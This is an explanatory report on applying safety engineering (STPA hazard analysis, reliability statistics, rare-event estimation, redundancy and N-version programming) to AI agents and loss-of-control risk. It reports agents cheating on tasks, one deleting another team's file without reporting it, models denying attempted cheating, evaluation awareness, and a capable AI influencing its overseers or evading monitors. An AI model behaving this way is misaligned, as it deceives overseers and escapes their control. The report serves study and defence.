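| The manager does not give the permission | A fix for a serious security flaw is ready at night, and no engineer is available to deploy it | H2 |
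| The manager gives the permission | It covers a database in which nobody can reverse a mistaken deletion | H1 |
| The timing or order is wrong | The agent can deploy from Monday, but the tool for undoing its changes is not ready until Friday | H1 |
| The permission ends too soon or lasts too long | It expires halfway through an update, or a two-week trial is still running when a new model replaces the one that the company tested | H2, H1 |

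The first row is easy to forget, since refusing a permission feels safe.

Analysts then write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe action might happen or why a safe one might have no effect. Catalogues of past faults can suggest some of these scenarios. In the example of the trial permission that outlasts the tested model, the manager may know about the upgrade but assume that the approval covers any model, or the team that installed the new model may not have told the manager. The manager may withdraw the permission, but an old login may still work. Or the permission may end correctly, but a deployment that the agent scheduled earlier may still go ahead.

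Finally, analysts turn what they have found into constraints. Whenever the model changes, the agent must lose its permission to deploy until the manager renews it. Staff must rehearse undoing a bad change before anyone grants the permission. An engineer with permission to deploy must be on call whenever the agent lacks it. The company also needs rules for when prevention fails. If the agent keeps its permission after an upgrade, staff must detect this and review everything it has deployed since the upgrade.

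The manager now has a list of conditions for saying yes, but whether faster deployment is worth the remaining risk is still a matter of judgement.

### An AI company reconstructed from public documents

The largest public attempt to apply hazard analysis to advanced AI is *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, which Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham and colleagues presented in 2026. They studied a developer that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They consider control lost when people can no longer constrain, audit, reverse or halt the AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

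Carlucci and colleagues built a generic developer from the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the companies' reports on their models, and the law in California and the European Union. They considered FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP but rejected all three. A fault tree, for example, needs an identifiable triggering event, and a gradual loss of control may not have one.

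They used three methods instead. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) examines a written plan for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback. STPA looks for unsafe control actions. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) looks for ways ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result even when every control works as designed.

STECA produced about 50 findings of incompleteness or inconsistency. The public documents describe technical restrictions on the agent in some detail but say much less about who governs them. Four control actions had no named owner:

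- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the model can use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and producing quarterly summaries
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

These owners may well exist inside the companies, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge. But California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires the risk assessments, the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders can reasonably expect to be able to find out who is responsible for them.

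The documents also leave out who is responsible for the rules behind the technical restrictions. They describe a list of commands that the agent may run, for instance, but not who writes it. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, and if the company grants a hundred small exceptions over a year, nobody in the public record has the job of considering their combined effect.

The documents also name an executive who can expand deployment by allowing temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete. Carlucci and colleagues found no counterpart with the authority to reduce deployment. This slightly overstates the gap, because their own table of controllers says the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment when making scaling decisions. However, the documents name no one who can pull back a model already in use. That power is more urgent, since the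 reason to pull a model back may appear only after it is deployed.

The STPA part lists eight hazards and focuses on the hazard that safeguards do not match the deployed model's actual capabilities or autonomy. It sets three constraints to address this. Safeguards must match the model's capabilities and autonomy at all times. If they fall behind, the company must notice and either strengthen them or restrict the model. If losses have already occurred, the company must stop the model and not restart it until it has validated the safeguards against what the model can do.

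FRAM suggested that safeguards can fall behind the agent in two ways. A model upgrade can create a mismatch immediately, because staff calibrated the controls to the previous model. A mismatch can also develop over months, as exceptions accumulate and the agent produces more code under unchanged review rules. The same policies shape the agent's restrictions, the code reviews and the monitoring, so pressure to work faster tends to loosen all three at once.

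Carlucci and colleagues filled in three of the four types of unsafe action for changing an agent's permissions. They left the fourth, stopping too soon or lasting too long, blank for every action they examined. That makes sense for a command to shut down an agent, which is instantaneous, but a permission stays in effect after it is granted. A permission that remains after the model it was meant for is gone is a simple example of the hazard they chose to highlight.

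### Other applications to AI

Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues had already tried STPA on text-to-image systems, and in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted it for AI systems in general. Dobbe's example of a missing process model is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a risk classification system. Writing after the scandal, when the omission was obvious, Dobbe argued that the authorities would have seen the danger if they had modeled the effect of a false accusation on a family's finances and health.

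Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer something more like a checklist in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They provide AI-related prompts for each part of a control loop: the controller's decision rules, its model of the process, the process itself, and the sensors, actuators and delays. An AI system may be the controller, the thing under control, or both. They demonstrate the prompts on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

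The checklist covers only a simple loop in normal operation. It does not yet deal with groups of AI agents, systems that modify their own training, or systems with no single controller, which are among the cases that worry researchers most.

### Does STPA find more than the older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, STPA found all the accident scenarios that the traditional methods found, plus many others, at much lower cost. Both developed the method and teach it, and their handbook cites workshop presentations instead of setting out the data.

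Other comparisons gave more mixed results. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) got similar results from the two methods on a collision-avoidance system. In a controlled experiment, 21 students applied STPA, FMEA and fault trees to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They found more of the software safety requirements with STPA, but beginners needed more time to use it.

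The most encouraging report from the software industry comes from Google engineers Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss, writing for the computing association USENIX in 2024. They describe a program that automatically reduced a service's share of computing resources if the service was not using them. In 2021 the program received a falsely low figure for a critical service and calculated a new limit far below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object, but nobody received notice of the pending change. The cut took effect and caused a major outage.

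Engineers had worked much more on the program's calculations than on the data it received. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that STPA directs attention to this kind of feedback, and that analyses of other Google systems found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks. This is Google's own account, it concerns outages, and it doesn't show how many of the scenarios would ever have happened.

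A long list of scenarios can be a burden. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios for a structure with only three controllers. They found the list too detailed to use, so they had another copy of the model group the scenarios into 35 general types. They did not rank the types by importance because estimating likelihood would have required operational data that only developers have.

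Using language models does address the method's main practical drawback, the amount of skilled labour it takes. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool of this kind and finds new hazards in the tool itself, such as a report that goes out before errors are resolved, or a doctored system description that steers the analysis. If the system under study is also a language model, the two models may have learned from much the same data and could share blind spots.

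### Different analysts, limited information

Two teams that analyse the same system will probably produce different results, as Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge, because each team has to decide where the system ends, who counts as a controller and which losses matter. In one test, people carried out an STPA twice, and both the consistency and the accuracy of their results were only weak to moderate. Two STAMP studies of the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea had 65% of their causal factors in common, compared with 38% for a rival method.

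Defenders of STPA reply that it makes these judgements visible, so others can challenge them. Each constraint refers to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so a reviewer can see where two teams' analyses differ. This is an advantage over an expert's unexplained opinion. It is also a good reason to have more than one team do the analysis, and to be wary of any claim that a list of hazards is complete.

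Outsiders also cannot see inside an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues expected this to stop them, but it mostly didn't, because the public documents contained enough to build a plausible control structure. However, they could not establish whether any of the hazards exists at a real developer. The lack of access limits FRAM most, because it is meant for observing how people actually work, and they had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work. Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures, such as the number and age of exceptions to the agent's restrictions, and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

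Nobody has yet shown that STPA prevents accidents with advanced AI. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a prevented accident leaves no record. A more practical test would be to give analysts a description of an AI system as it was before a known incident, without telling them about the incident, and see whether they find the cause. Leveson and Thomas say that in some trials of this kind in other industries, only the analysts using STPA found it. Researchers could run the same trial on recent AI incidents.

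### When the controlled process can plan

The hardest objection to using methods from older industries is that an AI agent, unlike a reactor, might study its operators. FRAM explicitly assumes that variation comes from people and machines doing their best in imperfect conditions. Carlucci and colleagues accept that an agent working deliberately against its controls would break this assumption. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework could apply to systems with human-level or greater general intelligence.

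The problem extends beyond the technical controls. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay by a former risk modeller at the UK's AI Security Institute, takes its title from Leveson's best-known book. It points out that a capable AI system can "act back" on any level of the structure meant to control it, for example by influencing managers, regulators or public opinion. Even if the system has no such intention, automating research removes people who could have noticed a problem and reported it. The essay concludes that loss of control is partly a security problem, and more likely to happen through a series of breaches than in a single moment.

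STPA handles this better than FRAM because it defines a hazard without reference to its cause. An agent with more permissions than its task requires is dangerous whether it makes a mistake, follows a criminal's instructions or pursues its own plan, and the same constraint helps in all three cases. Carlucci and colleagues also include misleading feedback among their scenarios, so the method can at least represent deception.

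Analysts can systematically check every line in a diagram for four types of unsafe action, but the method is weak in its loss scenarios, because explaining how each action could come about still depends on the analysts' imagination. With a valve or a sensor, a scenario that nobody thought of is dangerous only if it happens by chance, whereas a capable agent could look for it.

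## Can testing show that a model fails rarely enough?

Hazard analysis identifies ways a system could cause harm, but it does not measure how often each will happen. A developer can estimate that by running the system many times and counting the failures. If the failure is rare, the count will probably be zero, and the developer then has to work out what zero failures show about the true failure rate.

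### What a clean record proves

Suppose a model fails with the same probability *p* on every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *N* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is very close to e^(−*Np*) when *p* is small. If the failure rate were high, a long clean record would be very unlikely. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record at 95% confidence, statisticians set this chance equal to 5%:

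e^(−*Np*) = 0.05, so *p* = −ln(0.05) / *N* ≈ 3 / *N*

After *N* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*N*. The 99% limit is about 4.6/*N*. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for functional safety, that matches this formula. To claim with 95% confidence that a protective system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, engineers need a history of 300,000 demands without a failure. For 99% confidence, they need 460,000.

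Ten million trials without a failure would be a very large test for a language model, and would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 3 in 10 million. At that rate, a model that receives a billion queries a day would fail 300 times a day. The true number may be zero, but the developer could not tell from the test. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion trials without a failure.

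If the failure rate is at the upper limit, the next *N* uses will bring three failures on average, however large *N* is. A test with no failures therefore gives good assurance for no more uses than it had trials. At a billion queries a day, ten million trials cover about 14 minutes of service.

Whether 300 failures a day would be acceptable depends on how often a failure leads to a loss. If one failure in a million does, there would be about one loss every nine years, but if one in a thousand does, there would be more than 100 a year. Testing the model alone gives no information about how often failures lead to losses, because that depends on the model's surroundings and on other safeguards.

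### Butler and Finelli's argument

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, applied this kind of reasoning to aircraft in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software can be given a failure rate because its inputs arrive unpredictably from the outside world, which makes its failures unpredictable too. This is true even though a program does not wear out and is either right or wrong about any given input.

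Butler and Finelli took a typical requirement for a flight-critical system, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail about once every 10 billion hours on average. An engineer testing one copy would wait an average of about 1.14 million years for the first failure. With ten copies the wait falls to 114,000 years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years. Butler and Finelli add that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten copies to be tested. By the 3/*N* rule, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the target would require failure-free testing for three times as long as these waits.

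Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models. Developers test a program until it fails, repair the fault and resume testing. Each repair tends to make failures rarer, so they can fit a curve to the failure rates and predict the rate after the latest repair. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli use, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the rate by roughly three quarters.

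For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the aircraft requirement means fewer than 3 failures in 10^15 inputs. The curve reaches that level after 23 repairs. But nobody can repair a fault until it appears, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Using the growth model would take less time than 1.14 million years, but still far too long. The calculation also assumes that the curve keeps its shape at failure rates that nobody has observed.

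That assumption is even weaker for a language model. A programmer can often correct a line of code without changing the rest, whereas further training to remove one bad behaviour may change others. Daniels and Tudor make the related point that, for ordinary software, 10,000 hours without a failure is much better evidence of reliability than 10,000 hours with ten failures, each followed by a repair. No known faults remain in either case, but more are likely to turn up in the second. Strictly, the count of failure-free hours has to restart with every new version.

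Butler and Finelli also rejected multiplying the failure rates of several separately written versions of a program, because the versions may fail together. They concluded that engineers must either accept lower reliability targets or give up on confirming the higher ones by experiment. Civil aviation took the second course. Its software standard, DO-178C, prescribes how to develop and check the code but does not let developers derive a failure rate from having followed those steps.

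### Can language models escape the argument?

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive few inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The expected test time is approximately

*R* × *K* × *t* / *P*

where *R* is the time needed to test one input, *K* is the number of inputs the system receives per hour, *t* is the length of the mission in hours and *P* is the permitted chance of failure. They kept the same one-in-a-billion target and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second.

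| Inputs received in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not think this helped much. A flight control system needs about ten inputs a second, and the tester cannot change that rate. Slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and someone must also check whether each answer is right.

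Language models have an advantage in testing because a developer can run many exact copies of a model in parallel. If each query takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies can answer ten million queries in under three hours.

However, copying the model shortens the test without reducing the number of trials. For a public chatbot, *K* has to cover the whole service. To have 95% confidence of no more than one failure in ten years at a billion queries a day, the developer would need about 11 trillion trials without a failure. Those trials would take as much computation as 30 years of normal service.

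The exception applies better to a narrow product. A hospital system that answers 1,000 questions a day answers 365,000 a year. About 1.1 million trials without a failure would be enough to limit the system to one expected failure a year, and a developer could run that many. The main cost would be checking the answers.

Daniels and Tudor doubt that software trials are independent. One of their examples is a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for almost four years, then fail on 29 February 2020. Another program has a counter that overflows after 65,535 runs. Running a million copies for an hour each would reveal neither fault, although statistically it counts as much testing as running one copy for a million hours. Daniels and Tudor prefer mathematical proof, and Tudor's company sells tools for it, but their examples are valid regardless.

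They accept that treating runs as independent may be reasonable for a simple program that stores nothing between them. A chatbot with fixed weights and no memory of earlier conversations comes close to this. An agent that works for weeks, keeps notes and edits its own files does not, so a thousand one-hour tests of it are weak evidence about how it will behave in its sixth week.

### The same question, asked 10,000 times

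Language models have a source of randomness that autopilots lack. A model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and developers usually have it pick one at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different answers, but many safety tests record only one.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured what testing only one answer per request misses. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' training. They first recorded one "greedy" answer to each request, in which the model always picks the most likely next piece of text. They then sampled 10,000 random answers to each request and had another model judge whether any were harmful.

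| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column gives the share of requests that drew at least one answer flagged as harmful, not the share of answers. For many requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer only once in thousands of attempts. The judge's mistakes could also inflate the figure. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never misbehaved. The true increase may therefore be smaller, but sampling a single answer per request is still a poor guide to rare behaviour.

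### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, and it still misses behaviour that occurs once in a million. Engineers and financial analysts have long used importance sampling to estimate how often such rare events happen. They simulate an altered system in which the event is more common, then correct the estimate for the alteration.

Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. They draw *k* answers from this copy and calculate

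estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the altered copy gives it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The sum runs over all *k* answers.

Suppose the altered copy is 10,000 times more likely than the original to give each harmful answer, so that the copy gives harmful answers 1% of the time and the original gives them once in a million. Among 1,000 answers from the copy, about ten will be harmful, and each is counted as 1/10,000 of a harmful answer. These add up to about 0.001, and dividing by 1,000 gives the original's rate of one in a million. With ordinary sampling from the original, the tester would need about a million answers to see one harmful answer.

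In the experiments, the method matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in response to harmless questions.

The estimate is right on average only if the altered copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. For the estimate to be reliable in practice, the copy must also produce each important kind of harmful answer often enough. If it rarely produces one kind, most tests will miss that kind and give too low a rate, while an occasional test will include an answer of that kind with an enormous weight and give far too high a rate. The tester cannot tell from the samples alone what is missing. The method also needs access to the inside of the model, so outsiders cannot use it on a closed model without the company's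 help.

Angell and colleagues also had another model reword the requests in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and without trying to deceive. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. On one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's rate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. So 10,000 harmless answers to one wording, though strong evidence about that wording, are little evidence of how the model will respond when a user phrases the request differently.

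### From tested questions to untested ones

Developers therefore need to estimate how likely the worst question among millions is to produce a bad answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers also use to predict the worst flood in a century. The paper estimates the probability that each test question will produce a bad answer, then extrapolates from the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest among a much larger number of questions.

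Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that *n* new questions include at least one with a failure rate above some threshold as 1 − *F*^*n*, where *F* is the share of all questions at or below the threshold. If one question in 100,000 is above the threshold, a test of 1,000 questions has only a 1% chance of including such a question, but a service that receives a million questions will almost certainly receive one.

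Measuring each question's failure rate by sampling took too much computation, so Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed bad answer as a stand-in. Angell and colleagues replaced this stand-in with their own estimates. They split 7,725 reworded requests at random, used 30% to make a forecast and compared it with results from the other 70%. The forecast was accurate, but the test was easier than forecasting failures for real users, who will ask about things that no tester thought of. All the requests were rewordings of the same 309, so for most requests in the second group, the first group probably contained another rewording of the same original.

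Like a reliability growth model, such a forecast extends a curve beyond the data. It can help estimate how a known type of failure grows with use, as long as later questions come from the same source as the test questions.

### The methods of autumn 2026

Several groups have since tried to estimate the probabilities of rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (September 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method needed over 800 times less computing than ordinary sampling, including the computing used to prepare an altered copy of the model. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

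These events were very simple, such as a particular word appearing within the next 50 pieces of text, and the models were small, with at most 2.6 billion adjustable values. Yang and colleagues chose word events because they could calculate the true probabilities in another way. When the event required three words in any order, the method's largest efficiency gain over ordinary sampling fell to about 11 times, and for the more common combinations it was less efficient than ordinary sampling.

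Their choice of events reflects a difficulty similar to the one Butler and Finelli described. Checking a one-in-a-billion estimate to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 100 billion runs, which nobody can do for a realistic failure such as an agent deleting important data. A method that works well on the events researchers can check may therefore still fail on the realistic ones they most need to estimate.

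*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) presents a way to estimate the frequency of a rare event without using an altered copy of the model. The method starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it duplicates some of the partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, drops some of the others, and adjusts how much each remaining answer counts so that the estimate stays correct on average. On a story-writing task where toxic endings occurred about once in 80,000 attempts, the best version was 2.16 times as efficient as ordinary sampling.

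They also tested Angell and colleagues' method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. Its average estimates were wrong by 31%, 44% and 129% in three categories of harm, compared with 14%, 16% and 26% for their own method. Each figure rests on only five repetitions. Even the 129% error is only a factor of about two, and rewording a request can change the rate by far more. A third method did worse, giving an estimate of zero for a behaviour that occurred about once in 400 answers.

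The method of Liu and colleagues also lets a company reuse its old samples if it widens its definition of harm after the test. By contrast, an altered copy aimed at the old definition may hardly ever produce the newly included answers. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the two methods that aim at a particular event underestimated the rate by about 60% under the widest definition.

Underestimating how often a model fails is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, by Parulekar and Liu (2026), shows that the best estimation method depends on how much worse one error is than the other. Their own method did well when both errors were treated as equally bad. When underestimates were treated as much worse, a rival method that tends to overestimate did better. They used very small models, with one to four layers, but the general point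 is that a company should decide which error it fears more before it chooses a method.

### How today's agents compare with engineering targets

Much of the bad behaviour that testers find in agents is common enough to measure without any of these techniques. One test in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents built on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates ranging from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent had to free space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

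These figures can't be compared directly with the failure limits in the engineering standard IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels. For protective systems that act only occasionally, the second-lowest level allows dangerous failures on between 0.1% and 1% of demands. A rate of 0.8% falls within that range, but Gray Swan counts runs in which an agent cheated, whether or not this endangered anyone. For systems that work continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour, and the strictest level requires fewer than one per 100 million hours. Converting a share of runs into an hourly rate of dangerous failures would require knowing how long the runs last and how often cheating is dangerous.

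Gray Swan's figure is also an average over 25 equally weighted scenarios. A company's own work might give an agent the chance to cheat rarely or constantly, so the agent's cheating rate there could differ from this average. The test repeats each variant of a scenario five times, and five runs without cheating are compatible with a cheating rate of up to 45% on that variant. The average over all the scenarios is more precise, and the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance.

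Other tests have produced very different rates, partly because they count different things. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models' attempts at a set of cybersecurity tasks and compared the results with those of two earlier audits.

| Test | What the rate describes | Cheating |
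|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | Runs, averaged over 25 scenarios | 0.8% to 62.8%, depending on the model |
| AI Security Institute | Runs of cybersecurity tests, 475 per model | 9.1% to 14.1% for four models |
| Kouremetis | Successful runs only | 37.1% |
| Earlier audit by NIST | All logs of one cybersecurity benchmark | 0.3% |
| Earlier audit known as Meerkat | Successful runs only | 3.4% |

With 475 runs, the margin of error around a rate of 12% is about three percentage points, so the differences the institute found between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (14.1%), GPT-5.5 (11.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) may be due to chance. The gap between 3.4% and 37.1% is less likely to be. The two audits covered different models and runs, and they may also have differed in how closely the auditors looked and what they counted as cheating.

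At these rates, even the best model would cheat about eight times in every 1,000 tasks that resemble Gray Swan's scenarios, which an agent might do in a day. A few hundred test runs are enough to show that an agent is unfit for work in which cheating would be dangerous, because a handful of failures can rule it out. Showing that a model is safe is much harder and may require an impractical number of successful runs.

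### Three assumptions behind every test

The 3/*N* limit holds only for the mix of inputs in the test, so that mix must match the system's operational profile, the mix of inputs it receives in real use. More trials of the same kind will not correct a mismatch. Daniels and Tudor cite the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose operational profile differed only slightly from that of Ariane 4, but with catastrophic results for the software. For a general-purpose model, developers can sample past conversations, with suitable protection for privacy, and test new versions on them. These tests are good evidence of how a new version would perform for the users sampled, but poor evidence of how it would perform in a new product or under deliberate attack.

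**A judge that recognises failure.** People cannot read ten million answers, so developers usually have another model judge them. If the judge detects only a share *d* of failures, the upper limit rises from 3/*N* to 3/(*dN*). A judge that catches half of them would double the limit in the earlier example, from 300 failures a day to 600. If the judge never detects some type of failure, such as a subtle error in a chemical procedure or a well-hidden flaw in a program, then *d* is zero for that type, and a clean record is no evidence about how often it occurs. A judge that raised false alarms on one in 10,000 answers would produce 1,000 of them in ten million trials, and people would have to review each one before calling the record clean.

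Testers cannot rely on a model to report its own failures. The AI Security Institute found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules, but testers who relied on their answers would still have missed failures.

**A system that does not react to being tested.** A valve behaves the same whether or not an engineer is watching it, but a language model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability known as evaluation awareness. Its failure rate in trials may then be lower than its failure rate in use. Ordinary software can have the same problem if someone has planted a hidden function that runs only under particular conditions. Daniels and Tudor point out that such a program may work normally for years until those conditions arise. In both cases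 the failures depend on something that the tests never include, so running ten billion clean trials instead of ten million would still give the developer no evidence about those failures.

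## Do backup systems and independent checks make AI safer?

Testing cannot show that one component fails less than once in a billion uses, but engineers can reach such figures on paper through redundancy, which means combining several less reliable components. A spare can take over when the main part breaks, or three computers can work on the same problem and the system can use the majority answer. A layered defence places different barriers one behind another, so a danger has to get past all of them.

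Suppose three checks screen an AI agent's actions, and each misses 1% of harmful ones. If they miss independently, all three miss the same harmful action with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or once in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as a gap in their training examples. That cause alone makes all three miss one harmful action in a thousand. The other misses, at 0.9% per check, coincide less than once in a million and add almost nothing to that rate.

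So the combined checks miss a thousand times more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though each check is as good as before. A fourth check with the same gap would add almost no protection, while halving the number of shared misses would halve the overall miss rate. When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. The value of redundancy depends mostly on how rare these failures are.

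### Why independence suits hardware better than software

Hardware wears out more or less at random. Butler and Finelli accept in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991) that redundant computers may fail independently if they have separate casings and power supplies, electrical isolation and enough shielding. Even then, a design mistake can make them all fail. One aircraft crashed because a single mode of vibration damaged all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

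Copies of the same program are no protection against a bug, because every copy contains it. In the 1970s researchers therefore proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs from one specification and the system follows the majority. With three versions that each fail with probability *p*, the majority is wrong when at least two fail. If the failures are independent, this happens with probability

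3*p*² − 2*p*³, or about 3*p*² when *p* is small.

If each version fails independently once in a million runs, a majority fails together about three times in a trillion runs. For a program that runs once a second, that is roughly one failure in 100 million hours. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli could say only that the chance of failure in an hour is between zero and about 1%.

Testing cannot settle which figure is right. In another of their examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so two independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably still show no joint failures, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

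Some systems only need to detect that two programs disagree. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control its flaps and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much for too long. This was safe because the crew could land by other means. Swedish railways ran two signalling programs in the Gothenburg area and turned the signals red when the results differed. Both designs depend on having a safe fallback, and neither detects a mistake that both programs make.

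### Knight and Leveson's experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. It did this by evaluating 15 conditions, many of them geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. After each program passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

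Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But the programs failed together far more often than chance would explain, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The students had also largely agreed on which parts of the problem were hardest.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed the result. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce faults that made programs fail together.

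### The same experiment with coding agents

N-version programming remained rare outside fields such as aviation and railways, partly because several teams cost several times as much as one. Coding agents have removed most of that cost. In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the 1986 specification to 69 combinations of agent software, language model and programming language (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*). Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests and were then tested on a million random inputs. The table's 1986 counts of joint failures come from a blog post, Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

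| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents' programs were more reliable on average, but Shape of Code points out that later human programmers also did much better than the 1986 students. The smaller gap between the last two rows doesn't mean that the agents' failures were closer to independent, because one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the expected joint failures. Among the 13 programs written in Pascal, two or more failed together on 419 inputs, when fewer than three such inputs would be expected if the failures were independent.

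Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs (17,296 groups) and took each group's majority result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs, and the worst group failed 419 times.

The published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A group of three containing two or more of the 18 gets all 419 wrong, and nearly every other group gets none wrong. Voting is therefore very effective against a mistake that one program makes alone. The worst program produced more than half of all the single-program failures, and two correct programs always outvote it. But voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three share. If the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the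 million inputs.

### Where the shared errors came from

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which test whether three points fit inside a circle. The right method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary, so the programs wrongly reported that the points did not fit.

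A rarer error came from an ambiguous rule about angles. Programmers could follow it in two ways that are equivalent in exact mathematics but give different answers once the program rounds its numbers.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits the errors in the rule about angles better than those involving circles, where the requirement seems clear and the programs used a familiar formula instead of the correct one. A clearer specification would remove an ambiguity, but a wrong method would still be tempting.

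Using different programming languages or agent systems did not remove the shared errors either. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems.

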